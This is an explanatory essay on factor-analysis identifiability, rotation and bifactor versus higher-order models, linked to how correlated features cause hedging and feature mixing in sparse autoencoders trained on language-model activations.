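| Variable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| Factor 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.11 |

The true loadings minimise Q when p = 0.5 but not when p = 1. Tilting the second factor towards the first by a small angle δ lowers each variable's loading on factor 1 by about δ times its loading on factor 2. For variables 5, 6 and 7, this reduces the sum of absolute loadings by (0.15 + 1.29 + 0.11)δ = 1.55δ. For variables 2 and 4, it turns zeros into small negative loadings, which adds (0.27 + 1.04)δ = 1.31δ. The sum falls overall, so with p = 1 the method replaces two true zeros with nonzero loadings and produces a correlation that does not exist.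 With p = 0.5, the increase from making those zeros nonzero is proportional to √δ, which is far larger than δ for small angles, so the loadings stay at zero.

In general, the method recovers the true loadings from a large enough sample only if they uniquely minimize Q for the chosen p. To exaggerate the difference between exponents, Liu and colleagues simulated a case that meets this condition for p = 0.5 but not for p = 1. They used 18 tests, each loading on two of three factors, and 3,000 people. The procedure correctly identified 97% of the zero loadings with p = 0.5 and 73% with p = 1. In simulations where both exponents met the condition, they gave almost the same results. With 30 tests, five factors and 1,600 people, the mean squared error was 0.002 for both exponents and for geomin, 0.006 for oblimin and 0.007 for promax.

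A smaller p is not always better, because the criterion then has many local minima where the calculation can get stuck. Liu and colleagues advise trying p = 1 first, using its solution as the starting point for a smaller value such as 0.5, and reducing p further if the results differ substantially.

Both exponents gave similar loadings for a 50-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, completed by 609 British men, and most items loaded mainly on the trait they were meant to measure. Most factor correlations were similar too, but the correlation between emotional stability and conscientiousness was 0.01 with p = 0.5 and 0.15 with p = 1. A psychologist might see the first value as evidence that the traits are unrelated and the second as evidence of a weak link.

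### When sparse loadings are identifiable

Knowing exactly which loadings are zero may not be enough to determine the rest. Sturma's *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* studies when the covariances determine them, assuming uncorrelated factors. A pattern of zeros is identifiable if, for almost all values of the nonzero loadings, the covariances determine every loading and unique variance, except that the signs of all the loadings on a factor can be flipped together.

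One of Sturma's examples has five measurements of city districts. A first factor affects population, employment, services and house values, and a second affects schooling, services and house values. Only the first factor links population to employment and services, so the three covariances among those variables are products of pairs of its loadings. Writing σ for a covariance, the squared loading of population is

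λ² = σ(population, employment) × σ(population, services) / σ(employment, services)

Dividing the other covariances with population by this loading gives the first factor's remaining loadings. The analyst can then subtract the first factor's contribution and solve for the second the same way.

This step-by-step method fails for many patterns. Sturma counted patterns with up to seven variables and three factors, keeping only those whose rows and columns can be reordered so that the upper right triangle is all zeros, which is enough to fix the rotation. Only 174 of the 562 patterns were identifiable. In the other 388, the correlations do not determine how much of each variable's variance is unique, so the analyst doesn't know what there is to rotate. For up to nine variables and four factors, the best available criterion shows that 21,568 of 46,260 patterns are identifiable, and some of the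 others may be too.

Correlation between factors can make this problem easier. Suppose that only two tests load on a factor and that it is uncorrelated with every other factor. The two loadings must then be estimated from a single correlation, r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, and loadings of 0.8 and 0.8 fit no better than 0.9 and 0.71. If the factor instead has a correlation of φ with another factor, on which a third test loads λ₃, there are two more correlations, r₁₃ = λ₁φλ₃ and r₂₃ = λ₂φλ₃. Then λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃, which determines λ₁ and therefore λ₂. Requiring uncorrelated factors to simplify a model can therefore remove the information needed to estimate it.

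Identifiability also depends on assuming where the zeros are, and several patterns of zeros can fit the same data. The six tests have another solution with uncorrelated factors, in which the verbal tests load 0.8 on the first factor and 0 on the second, while the arithmetic tests load 0.48 and 0.64. This solution exactly reproduces the correlations of 0.64 within each group and 0.384 between groups. Once an analyst assumes its three zeros, the correlations determine the other loadings up to sign. It implies that arithmetic tests require verbal ability plus something else. Exchanging the two groups gives an equally good solution, in which verbal tests require arithmetical ability plus something else. The correlations cannot determine which explanation is right, or whether each group of tests measures a single ability and the two abilities are correlated.

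## What correlation between features does to sparse autoencoders

If we draw factors as arrows, as with the six tests, the angle between two arrows shows how strongly the factors correlate. In an SAE, however, the angle between two latents depends on their directions in the dictionary D, while their correlation depends on how their values vary together across tokens. Only this correlation corresponds to the factor correlations in Φ.

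### Angles and correlations

Suppose the features "French" and "legal" each have the value 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest. If both are present on 1% of tokens, the rate expected by chance, their correlation is 0. If both are present on 5%, their correlation is 0.44. The correlation does not depend on the directions in which the network stores the features.

| Feature directions | Both present on 1% of tokens | Both present on 5% of tokens |
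|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | cosine 0, correlation 0 | cosine 0, correlation 0.44 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | cosine 0.6, correlation 0 | cosine 0.6, correlation 0.44 |

The text determines the column, and the network's weights determine the row. Shi and colleagues represent these separately, using a distribution for the feature values and a matrix WᵀW for the overlaps between feature directions.

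Correlation between features is easy to confuse with overlap between their directions because the two have similar effects on the activations. If the features have variance 1, correlations Φ and directions W, the covariance matrix of the activations is WΦWᵀ, the same form as ΛΦΛᵀ in factor analysis. Two features with perpendicular directions and a correlation of 0.6 produce two coordinates with variance 1 and covariance 0.6. So do two uncorrelated features with the directions (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), whose cosine is 0.6. The covariances are the same in both cases, but sparsity makes it possible to tell them apart, because when only one feature is active on a token, the activation lies exactly along that feature's direction.

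Overlap between feature directions can also be mistaken for correlation between features when a researcher measures the features by projecting activations onto those directions. If two unit directions have a cosine of 0.6, the first projection is f₁ + 0.6f₂ and the second is 0.6f₁ + f₂. These projections correlate at 0.88 even if f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

### The causal inner product

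The angle between two directions also depends on the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The usual rule is to multiply matching coordinates and add the results. A different rule can give a different angle between the same two directions.

Yao and colleagues show that we can apply any invertible matrix A to the activations without changing any latent value, if we change the SAE's encoder and dictionary to match. The correlations between latents therefore stay the same, but the angles between dictionary directions can change. For example, one such matrix leaves (1, 0) alone and moves (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1), which changes the cosine between them from 0.6 to 0. The reconstruction loss generally changes too, unless A is a rotation or reflection. SAE training therefore relies on the usual inner product, even though the codes do not require it.

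In some parts of a network, what the network computes does not determine the usual angles between vectors. An attention layer compares a "query" vector from one token with a "key" vector from another by taking their inner product. In ordinary attention, applying an invertible matrix to all the queries and its inverse transpose to all the keys leaves every inner product unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that the angle between two keys is specific to one set of weights, since other weights can compute the same function with a different angle.

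Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for an inner product that reflects meaning. They considered concepts with two opposite values, such as male and female or English and French. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. For example, language and gender are causally separable because English and French each have a word for "king" and a word for "queen". A causal inner product makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal.

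These directions belong to the unembedding vectors, which a language model uses to score each token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. A causal inner product also links them to the directions used for steering. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), it turns a concept's unembedding direction into one that, when added to the model's internal state, promotes that concept without affecting causally separable ones. The explicit version, as *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives it, is

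⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀC⁻¹y

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Using C⁻¹ amounts to whitening, which means rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions.

A short calculation shows how this rule connects angles to correlations. Suppose that the unembedding vectors are sums of features with directions W and correlations Φ, and that there are exactly as many features as dimensions. Then C = WΦWᵀ, and

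WᵀC⁻¹W = Φ⁻¹

If two features have correlation φ, the cosine between their directions under the new rule is −φ. Features that are uncorrelated across the vocabulary are therefore perpendicular, whatever their usual angle. But φ is measured across vocabulary entries, each counted once, whereas the correlation between SAE latents is measured across tokens of text. The calculation also fails when there are more features than dimensions, as there are in superposition.

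Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that finding concepts perpendicular after whitening proves little, because whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. Even without whitening, random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, the typical cosine between them is about 0.02. A right angle is therefore evidence that concepts are separate only if inseparable concepts, measured the same way, form clearly different angles.

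### Too few latents

Correlation between feature values, unlike the angle between feature directions, pushes an SAE toward learning the wrong features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. Such an SAE can lower its error by mixing part of a feature that has no latent into the latent of a correlated feature, which they call hedging. Ideally, each latent would represent only one feature.

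In their simplest case, two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and the value 1 when present. The first appears alone on 30% of inputs, both appear on 10%, and the second never appears alone. The SAE has one latent, no offset, and the same direction in its encoder and decoder. Let θ be the angle by which this direction tilts from the first feature towards the second. The squared error is sin²θ when only the first feature is present and 1 − sin 2θ when both are, so the average error is

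0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The correct latent, with θ = 0, has an error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when the angle is about 17 degrees and the latent contains 0.96 of the first feature and 0.29 of the second. If the two percentages are swapped, the best angle is about 40 degrees, close to an equal mixture. In this small case the SAE is doing principal component analysis without subtracting the mean, since it finds the one direction that best reconstructs the inputs.

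Chanin and colleagues also trained single-latent SAEs with an offset. The first feature was present in 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the second appeared with it.

| Relation between the features | Second present when first is present | Second present when first is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature only |
| Second occurs only with first | 20% | 0% | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
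| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The first, plus some of the second |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The first, minus some of the second |

The percentages may explain why the mixing changes sign. The offset can supply the average amount of the second feature present when the latent is off, and the latent can add or subtract the difference when it is on. When the features were independent, there was no difference, and the offset learned 0.2 of the second feature, which is its average value.

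A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only in the positively correlated case. In that case, a mixed latent also responds to inputs that contain only the second feature, so it is active more often and incurs a larger penalty. In the other two cases, mixing does not make the latent more active, so it does not increase the penalty.

With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features perfectly under positive and negative correlation. Correlation therefore causes hedging only when the SAE has too few latents. When one feature implies the other, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption, a different fault in which the broad latent does not fire where the narrow one does.

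SAEs trained on language models probably have too few latents, but nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and colleagues needed an indirect test. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training both the enlarged SAE and the original. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its direction should move away from that feature. They measured how far the old directions shifted along the new latents and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions.

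For Gemma, the result was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it stayed above zero even with 65,536. A separate case study added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. This is what hedging predicts, but the random directions may be too weak a control. Trained latents follow the directions in which activations vary most, unlike random directions, so old latents might drift more along new latents even without hedging.

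### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still be unable to activate enough of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of features active per input, was 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latent values across a whole batch of inputs, so the researcher can set the average number of active latents exactly, including to a fraction.

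The SAE learned all five features perfectly with L0 set to 2. With L0 set to 1.8, the latents for features two through five each acquired a positive component of the first feature, but no components of one another's features. This happened even though training began from the correct solution. Changing the correlations to −0.4 made the components negative. There was no mixing without correlation, and mixing increased as L0 fell further below 2.

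The offset can also explain the sign here. If two features are each present on 40% of inputs and their presence has a correlation of 0.4, the first is present on 64% of inputs that contain the second and 24% of inputs that do not. An SAE that leaves the first feature out of its code can reduce its error by adding some of that feature to the second feature's latent. With a correlation of −0.4, the percentages are 16% and 56%, so the SAE should subtract some instead.

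Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove only part of this. They show that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. In their numerical example, the first of two features appears alone on 40% of inputs and both appear on another 40%, but only one latent may be active. The correct dictionary has an average error of 0.4. Replacing the first latent with a 3-to-2 mixture of the two features lowers the error to 0.154. But the proof assumes positive feature values and an SAE without offsets. Under those assumptions the mixing is always positive, so the evidence for the sign rule comes from the experiments.

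A larger model had 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also produced mixtures, but many latents were still correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. Lowering L0 to 11 during training allowed an SAE that started with L0 too high to recover, but an SAE that started with L0 too low never fully recovered.

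Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions as a warning sign that latents are mixing features in language models. If all the features are perpendicular and two unit-length latent directions each have a component of 0.3 along the same third feature, their cosine is 0.09 instead of 0. In the 50-feature model, this average was lowest at the true L0.

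They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. The average cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 classification tasks, using only a few latents for each, also peaked near 200. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100. If an L0 of about 200 is right, many published latents are mixtures of features, and steering a model with one of them may change several features at once.

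The agreement between the two measures is reasonable evidence that very low values of L0 are harmful, but weaker evidence for any exact value. For one layer of Gemma, the average cosine was almost flat over a wide range, and its minimum did not coincide with the best classification. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to improve while others deteriorated, so there may be no single correct value. The cosine measure also assumes that the network's own features are close to perpendicular under the usual inner product. If related features overlap, the dictionary with the smallest overlaps is not the most accurate. Classification scores have limits too. Shi and colleagues note that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

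### A benchmark with known features

Small artificial models may leave out whatever makes real activations hard to decompose. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a much larger artificial model, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at a time. The features' directions overlap slightly, and the features range from common to very rare.

The benchmark generates correlated features with a factor model. Each feature has a hidden Gaussian score, and the feature becomes a candidate for activation when its score exceeds a threshold. The correlations among the scores are

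Σ = FFᵀ + diag(δ)

where F contains the loadings of the 16,384 features on 25 common factors and δ contains the variances of the unique factors. This is the common factor model with uncorrelated factors, applied to the features themselves instead of to the activations.

The benchmark adds hierarchy separately, by arranging 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, in which each feature above the bottom level has four children. A tree might contain "animal", then "dog" and "bird", then particular breeds. A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time. The child's value rises and falls with its parent's.

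Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there were features. They matched each latent to the most similar true feature and used the F1 score to measure how well it detected that feature. The F1 score combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects), and a perfect detector scores 1.

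No type of SAE recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best, with an F1 of about 0.88 at their best L0, but reconstructed the activations poorly. They are trained to reconstruct each activation from the first 128 latents alone, the first 512, the first 2,048 and the full set, which encourages the early latents to represent common, general features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed even more of the variance but recovered the features less well. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, performed similarly to BatchTopK SAEs, and both fell between Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs in reconstruction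 and feature recovery.

Logistic regression classifiers trained on the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained the information in a form that a linear classifier could use. But the SAEs were trained without labels, so the gap between them and the classifiers does not measure how much a better unsupervised method could achieve.

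Stronger correlations increased the variance that most SAEs explained and slightly lowered their F1 scores, as hedging predicts. The effect was small, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that overlapping directions and the hierarchy outweigh it. It may also be small because the correlations were weak. The loadings in F are random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the typical correlation between two scores is about 0.05, positive or negative. The strongest setting had a nominal standard deviation of 0.25, but the generator shrinks all the loadings if the common factors would explain more than 99% of any score. That keeps the typical correlation below 0.1, well below the 0.4 in the five-feature model. The benchmark therefore tests hierarchy much more severely than other kinds of correlation.

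### What a correlation parameter could do

In the earlier example of three verbal and three arithmetic tests, orthogonal rotation turned the correlation between the two abilities into small extra loadings because it requires factors to be uncorrelated. Hedging similarly puts a relation between feature values into the dictionary, but for a different reason. An SAE allows its latents to correlate, and in the toy models it recovered correlated features when it had enough latents and a high enough L0.

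A parameter like Φ would not fix a shortage of latents, since a feature without a latent would have no entry in it. Factor analysts face the same problem when they extract too few factors. A single factor fitted to the six tests by least squares loads about 0.70 on every test, and it is neither verbal nor arithmetic ability.

When the shortage is in active latents, a correlation parameter could in principle help. The SAE could use it to estimate how much of an omitted feature was probably present, without changing the direction of any latent. Suppose the new reconstruction is

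ĥ = D(I + B)z + c

where B contains the expected amounts of other features given the active ones. An ordinary SAE with the dictionary D(I + B) would produce exactly the same reconstruction, so the error cannot determine what belongs in D and what belongs in B. This is rotational indeterminacy again, and a solution would need further assumptions, such as a model of how the true feature values are distributed.

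If L0 is wrong, measuring the correlations between latents after training may not recover the correlations between features. Suppose an SAE has correctly learned the directions of the two features that are each present on 10% of tokens and together on 5%, but can activate only one latent at a time. If each latent is active on half of the tokens where both features are present, each is active on 7.5% of all tokens and they are never active together. The latents then correlate at −0.08, although the features correlate at 0.44.

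Existing remedies change the SAE's resources or penalties. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso proposed a "balance" matryoshka SAE, which gives each nested group of latents its own weight in the loss. Small groups hedge because they have few latents. Hedging adds parts of narrow features to a broad latent, while absorption subtracts them, so with the right weight the two errors can nearly cancel. In an artificial example with one broad feature and three equally common narrow ones, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result, but no single weight worked perfectly when the narrow features had different frequencies. On Gemma 2 2B, making each group's weight a quarter lower than the next larger group's improved several scores. These weights apply to whole groups of latents and do not describe how any two features are related.

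*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) allows latent values to be negative, so one latent can represent both "male" and "female", where a conventional SAE needs two latents that rarely occur together. Merging opposites removes some negative correlations, and AbsTopK outperformed TopK and JumpReLU SAEs in tests on four language models. But its objective contains only a reconstruction term and a limit on the number of active latents, so it too has no parameter for correlations between the remaining latents.

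Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to use the overlaps that mixing leaves in the dictionary to infer how features correlate. They would need to separate these from any overlaps between the network's own feature directions, but both kinds can produce the same cosine between two latents.

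## General factors: higher-order and bifactor models

An analyst who lets factors correlate still has to explain why they do. In the six-test example, a verbal and an arithmetical factor correlate at 0.6. Spearman explained the correlations among school subjects by a shared influence, and psychologists can explain correlations among factors the same way, with a broader ability that affects both factors. The two main ways to include such a general factor are higher-order and bifactor models. They often fit almost equally well, but the general factor has a different role in each.

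### A factor above the factors

In a higher-order model, a general factor explains the correlations among narrower factors, and the narrower factors explain the correlations among the tests. For the six tests, write V and A for the verbal and arithmetical factors and g for the general factor:

V = γ₁g + d₁

A = γ₂g + d₂

The loadings γ₁ and γ₂ measure how strongly g affects each ability. The remainders d₁ and d₂ are uncorrelated with g and with each other. If V, A and g all have variance 1, the correlation between V and A is γ₁γ₂, which must equal 0.6.

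Many pairs of numbers have a product of 0.6, so the correlations do not determine the two loadings. By convention, analysts usually set them equal, which makes each √0.6, or about 0.775. A loading of 1 for verbal ability and 0.6 for the other factor would fit just as well, and would make verbal ability identical to the general factor.

Three narrower factors have three correlations, just enough to determine their three loadings on the general factor. As long as no loading comes out above 1, the higher-order model fits exactly as well as a model with three correlated factors, so its fit is no evidence for a general factor. Four narrower factors have six correlations and only four loadings, so the higher-order model can fail to fit. If φ₁₂ is the correlation between the first two factors, and so on, the model requires φ₁₂φ₃₄, φ₁₃φ₂₄ and φ₁₄φ₂₃ to be equal. This is Spearman's check, applied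 to factors instead of tests.

### The Schmid–Leiman transformation

Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford proposed the bifactor model in 1937. Each test loads directly on a general factor and on one group factor, and all the factors are usually uncorrelated. In 1957, John Schmid and John Leiman published a way to rewrite a higher-order model as a bifactor model.

For the six tests, the transformation takes two steps. Each verbal test is 0.8V plus a unique factor ε. Replacing V with its two parts gives

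x = 0.8(0.775g + d₁) + ε = 0.62g + 0.8d₁ + ε

The remainder d₁ has a variance of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so its standard deviation is about 0.632. Rescaling it to a group factor s₁ with variance 1 gives

x = 0.62g + 0.51s₁ + ε

The arithmetic tests work the same way.

| | General factor | Verbal group factor | Arithmetical group factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Each arithmetic test | 0.62 | 0 | 0.51 |

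Two tests from the same group share both factors, so they correlate at 0.62² + 0.51² = 0.64. Two tests from different groups share only the general factor and correlate at 0.62² = 0.384. These are the original correlations, which the model with two correlated factors and the model with two uncorrelated factors also reproduced.

If we instead choose loadings of 1 and 0.6 for the two abilities, the transformation gives the earlier solution, in which verbal ability is the general factor and arithmetic requires verbal ability plus something else. The six tests are therefore compatible with a range of general factors, from purely verbal ability to purely arithmetical ability.

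### Direct and indirect effects

In the table above, the general loading is 1.22 times the group loading for every test. In a higher-order model, this ratio is always the same for all tests within a group. A test with a loading of λ on its narrower factor has a general loading of λγ and a group loading of λ√(1 − γ²), so the ratio is γ/√(1 − γ²), which doesn't depend on λ. An ordinary bifactor model doesn't have this proportionality constraint, so two verbal tests can combine the general and verbal factors in different proportions.

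Yung, Thissen and McLeod (1999), in *On the Relationship between the Higher-Order Factor Model and the Hierarchical Factor Model*, proved that the higher-order model is a special case of the bifactor model. They also showed that any unrestricted bifactor model is equivalent to a higher-order model in which the general factor affects the tests directly as well as through the narrower factors.

The two models therefore differ in how general ability affects test scores. In the higher-order model, it improves a vocabulary score only by improving verbal ability. Once we know someone's verbal ability, also knowing their general ability doesn't help us predict the score. In the bifactor model, general ability affects the score directly, and the verbal group factor is what the verbal tests share beyond general ability.

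As a result, "verbal" means different things in the two models. In the six-test example, the verbal factor correlates at 0.775 with g, while the verbal group factor is uncorrelated with it. A person with above-average verbal ability can still score below average on the group factor if their verbal ability is lower than their general ability would predict.

The constraint makes a visible difference in an example from SAS's *The CALIS Procedure*, a manual for statistical software. It fits both models to Thurstone's correlations among nine tests taken by 213 people. The tests form three groups of three: verbal comprehension, word fluency and reasoning. The loadings for the reasoning tests, with signs chosen to be positive, are:

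| Test | Higher-order: general | Higher-order: group | Ratio | Bifactor: general | Bifactor: group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter series | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.41 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Pedigrees | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.68 |
| Letter grouping | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 1.30 |

The bifactor model estimates six more parameters than the higher-order model, and it lowers chi-square, a measure of misfit, from 38.2 to 24.2. If the proportionality constraint were true, an improvement at least this large would occur about 3% of the time, so the bifactor model fits significantly better by the usual 5% standard.

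The individual correlations suggest another reading. Much of the higher-order model's misfit involves Pedigrees, which correlates at 0.54 on average with the three verbal tests, whereas the model predicts 0.43. The bifactor model raises the prediction to 0.51 by giving Pedigrees a higher general loading. But this also raises its predicted correlation with the word-fluency tests from 0.36 to 0.39, though the observed average is 0.35. Pedigrees therefore has more in common with the verbal tests than the higher-order model predicts, but not with the word-fluency tests. The simplest explanation may be that Pedigrees requires some verbal ability and so should also load on the verbal factor. Neither model allows this, but the bifactor model can partly reproduce the effect through the higher general loading.

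### Why good fit misleads

In studies of mental ability, the bifactor model usually fits the data better than the higher-order model. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* found this in more than 90% of comparisons. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* considers three possible reasons: the bifactor model may be true, fit statistics may be biased towards it, or the abilities may form a network of direct influences that the bifactor model happens to approximate better.

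In *The limitations of model fit in comparing the bi-factor versus higher-order models*, Murray and Johnson (2013) tested their suspicion that the bifactor model's extra loadings absorb small complications that both models leave out. They simulated scores for 500 people at a time from a higher-order model based on a real set of 21 cognitive tests. One dataset followed the model exactly. Others added extra loadings and correlations between the unique factors of different tests, with values of only 0.1 or 0.2. These additions often made the fit statistics favour the bifactor model, even though the general factor in the simulation acted only through narrower factors.

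Common fit indices can favor the wrong model even without complications. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better* also reports simulations by Morgan and colleagues with four narrower factors and three tests for each. When the higher-order model was true, the indices favored the bifactor model 64–72% of the time with 200 people and 66–83% with 800. When the bifactor model was true, they favored it 85–97% of the time with 200 people and always with 800.

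*The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* argues that these error rates weaken any single comparison but not the combined result of many large ones. The argument deals reasonably well with chance errors, and the bifactor model wins more than 90% of the comparisons, which is more than Morgan's simulations would produce if the higher-order model were always true. But errors average out only if they differ between datasets. If most test batteries contain a few neglected extra loadings, as Thurstone's nine tests seem to, all the comparisons will be biased in the same direction.

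A bifactor model may also fit data well when the data have no structure. *Rethinking Complexity in item response theory models* (2016) defines a model's fitting propensity as its ability to fit diverse patterns of data. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in fitting propensity, just as two curves with two parameters each can differ in flexibility.

Bonifay and Cai (2017), in *On the complexity of item response theory models*, fitted five models of test answers to 1,000 datasets drawn at random from all possible response patterns. Four had 20 free parameters: an exploratory factor model, a bifactor model, and two models that classify people by which skills they have. The fifth had a single ability and 21 parameters. The exploratory and bifactor models tended to fit whatever data they were given, while the single-ability model seldom fitted well despite its extra parameter.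 The bifactor model would probably have fitted other results too, so a close fit is weaker evidence for it than for the single-ability model.

Bader and Moshagen defended the bifactor model in 2022. They fitted common factor models to three million random covariance matrices and concluded that the models differed in fitting propensity mainly because they had different numbers of free parameters. If so, fit indices that adjust for the number of free parameters would allow a fair comparison.

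Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, replied that Bader and Moshagen had compared models with different numbers of parameters, and so could not separate the effect of the number of parameters from that of their arrangement. Bonifay and colleagues fitted models with equal numbers of parameters to 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 variables, and counted how often the misfit fell below a fixed but arbitrary threshold.

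Bifactor models with three, four and five group factors passed for 41.7%, 35.0% and 29.6% of the matrices, although all had 48 parameters. The pass rate fell because a group factor can adjust the correlation only between variables in its group, and dividing the variables into more groups leaves fewer pairs within groups. Of the 120 pairs among the 16 variables, the group factors covered 35, 24 and 18. A researcher who compares bifactor models with different numbers of group factors may therefore favour fewer groups for reasons unrelated to the data.

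Another of their comparisons partly supports Bader and Moshagen. A model with five correlated factors and a modified bifactor model, each with 42 parameters, each passed for about a quarter of the matrices, though not always the same ones. The modified model leaves one set of variables without a group factor and lets the other group factors correlate, so this result may not extend to the standard version. The random matrices included many negative correlations, which are rare among mental tests, so the percentages are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often a bifactor model would fit realistic data by accident.

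### Omega hierarchical

Since fit alone cannot settle the matter, psychologists also ask how much a general factor explains. The most common measure is omega hierarchical, the share of the variance in people's total scores that comes from the general factor:

ωₕ = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Var(total score)

Here λᵢ is the general loading of test i. The six general loadings add up to 3.72, and the square of that sum is 13.8. The variance of the total score is the sum of all 36 entries in the correlation table, 20.6. Omega hierarchical is therefore 13.8/20.6 = 0.67, so about two-thirds of the variance in total scores reflects the general factor.

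We can do a similar calculation for each group of tests. In the sum of the three verbal tests, the general factor accounts for 51% of the variance, the verbal group factor for 34%, and unique factors for the rest. A psychologist who reported this sum as a measure of specifically verbal strengths would mostly be reporting general ability. Supporters of bifactor models value this kind of result because models with only correlated factors do not separate general and group contributions.

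Another measure, explained common variance, divides the sum of squared general loadings by the sum of all squared loadings. It is 0.384/0.64 = 0.60 for the six tests. Researchers also check whether each group factor has consistently positive loadings and enough reliability to be worth interpreting.

These measures can reveal that a group factor explains very little, but they assume that the general factor is real. The four-test table produced by Thomson's bonds model has an omega hierarchical of 0.84, although no single general ability produced it. The measures can also depend on the analyst's conventions. In the solution where the general factor is purely verbal ability, omega hierarchical for the six tests is 0.72 instead of 0.67, and the data cannot determine which value is right.

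### The general factor of psychopathology

The dispute now matters most in research on mental disorders. Depression and anxiety often occur together, as do substance abuse and antisocial behaviour. Psychologists call the first cluster internalizing and the second externalizing, and the two clusters correlate at about 0.4 to 0.7. Since about 2012, several research groups have proposed that a general factor of psychopathology, or p, raises the risk of every disorder. They have usually represented it with a bifactor model.

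Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2019), in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, found 56 studies from 2010 to October 2017 that compared bifactor models with correlated factors. The bifactor model did better in 95% of them. To test whether these results were evidence for the bifactor model, they simulated data whose true structure was correlated factors.

The simulated population had three correlated factors, for distress, fear and externalizing, and eleven disorders. Its loadings and correlations came from an influential study of American adults that had favoured the bifactor model. Some versions of the population followed the three-factor model exactly. Others added one complication, with a strength of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, that the fitted models left out. Combining these versions with two types of data and nine sample sizes from 500 to 40,000 gave 180 conditions, each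 with 500 simulated datasets.

They compared several standard indices. RMSEA, CFI and TLI measure how closely a model fits, with different adjustments for its number of parameters. BIC adds a penalty for each parameter, which grows slowly with the sample size. For symptom counts, the average results were:

| What the fitted models left out | RMSEA, CFI and TLI | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mostly ties | Correct |
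| One disorder's loading on a second factor | Never correct | Correct, except in large samples with a loading of 0.3 or 0.5 |
| A link between two disorders on different factors | Mostly ties or wrong | Correct at 0.1, but wrong in larger samples at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| A link between two disorders on the same factor | RMSEA and TLI mostly correct, CFI mostly ties | Correct, except in large samples at 0.5 |

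For yes-or-no diagnoses, no index identified the correct model in 95% of datasets under any condition.

The ties in the first row follow from the algebra. We can rewrite three correlated factors as a higher-order model, and the Schmid–Leiman transformation turns that into a bifactor model with proportional loadings. Greene and colleagues confirmed that the bifactor model reproduced the population's covariances perfectly. Its good fit was justified in this case, but it was no reason to prefer a general factor.

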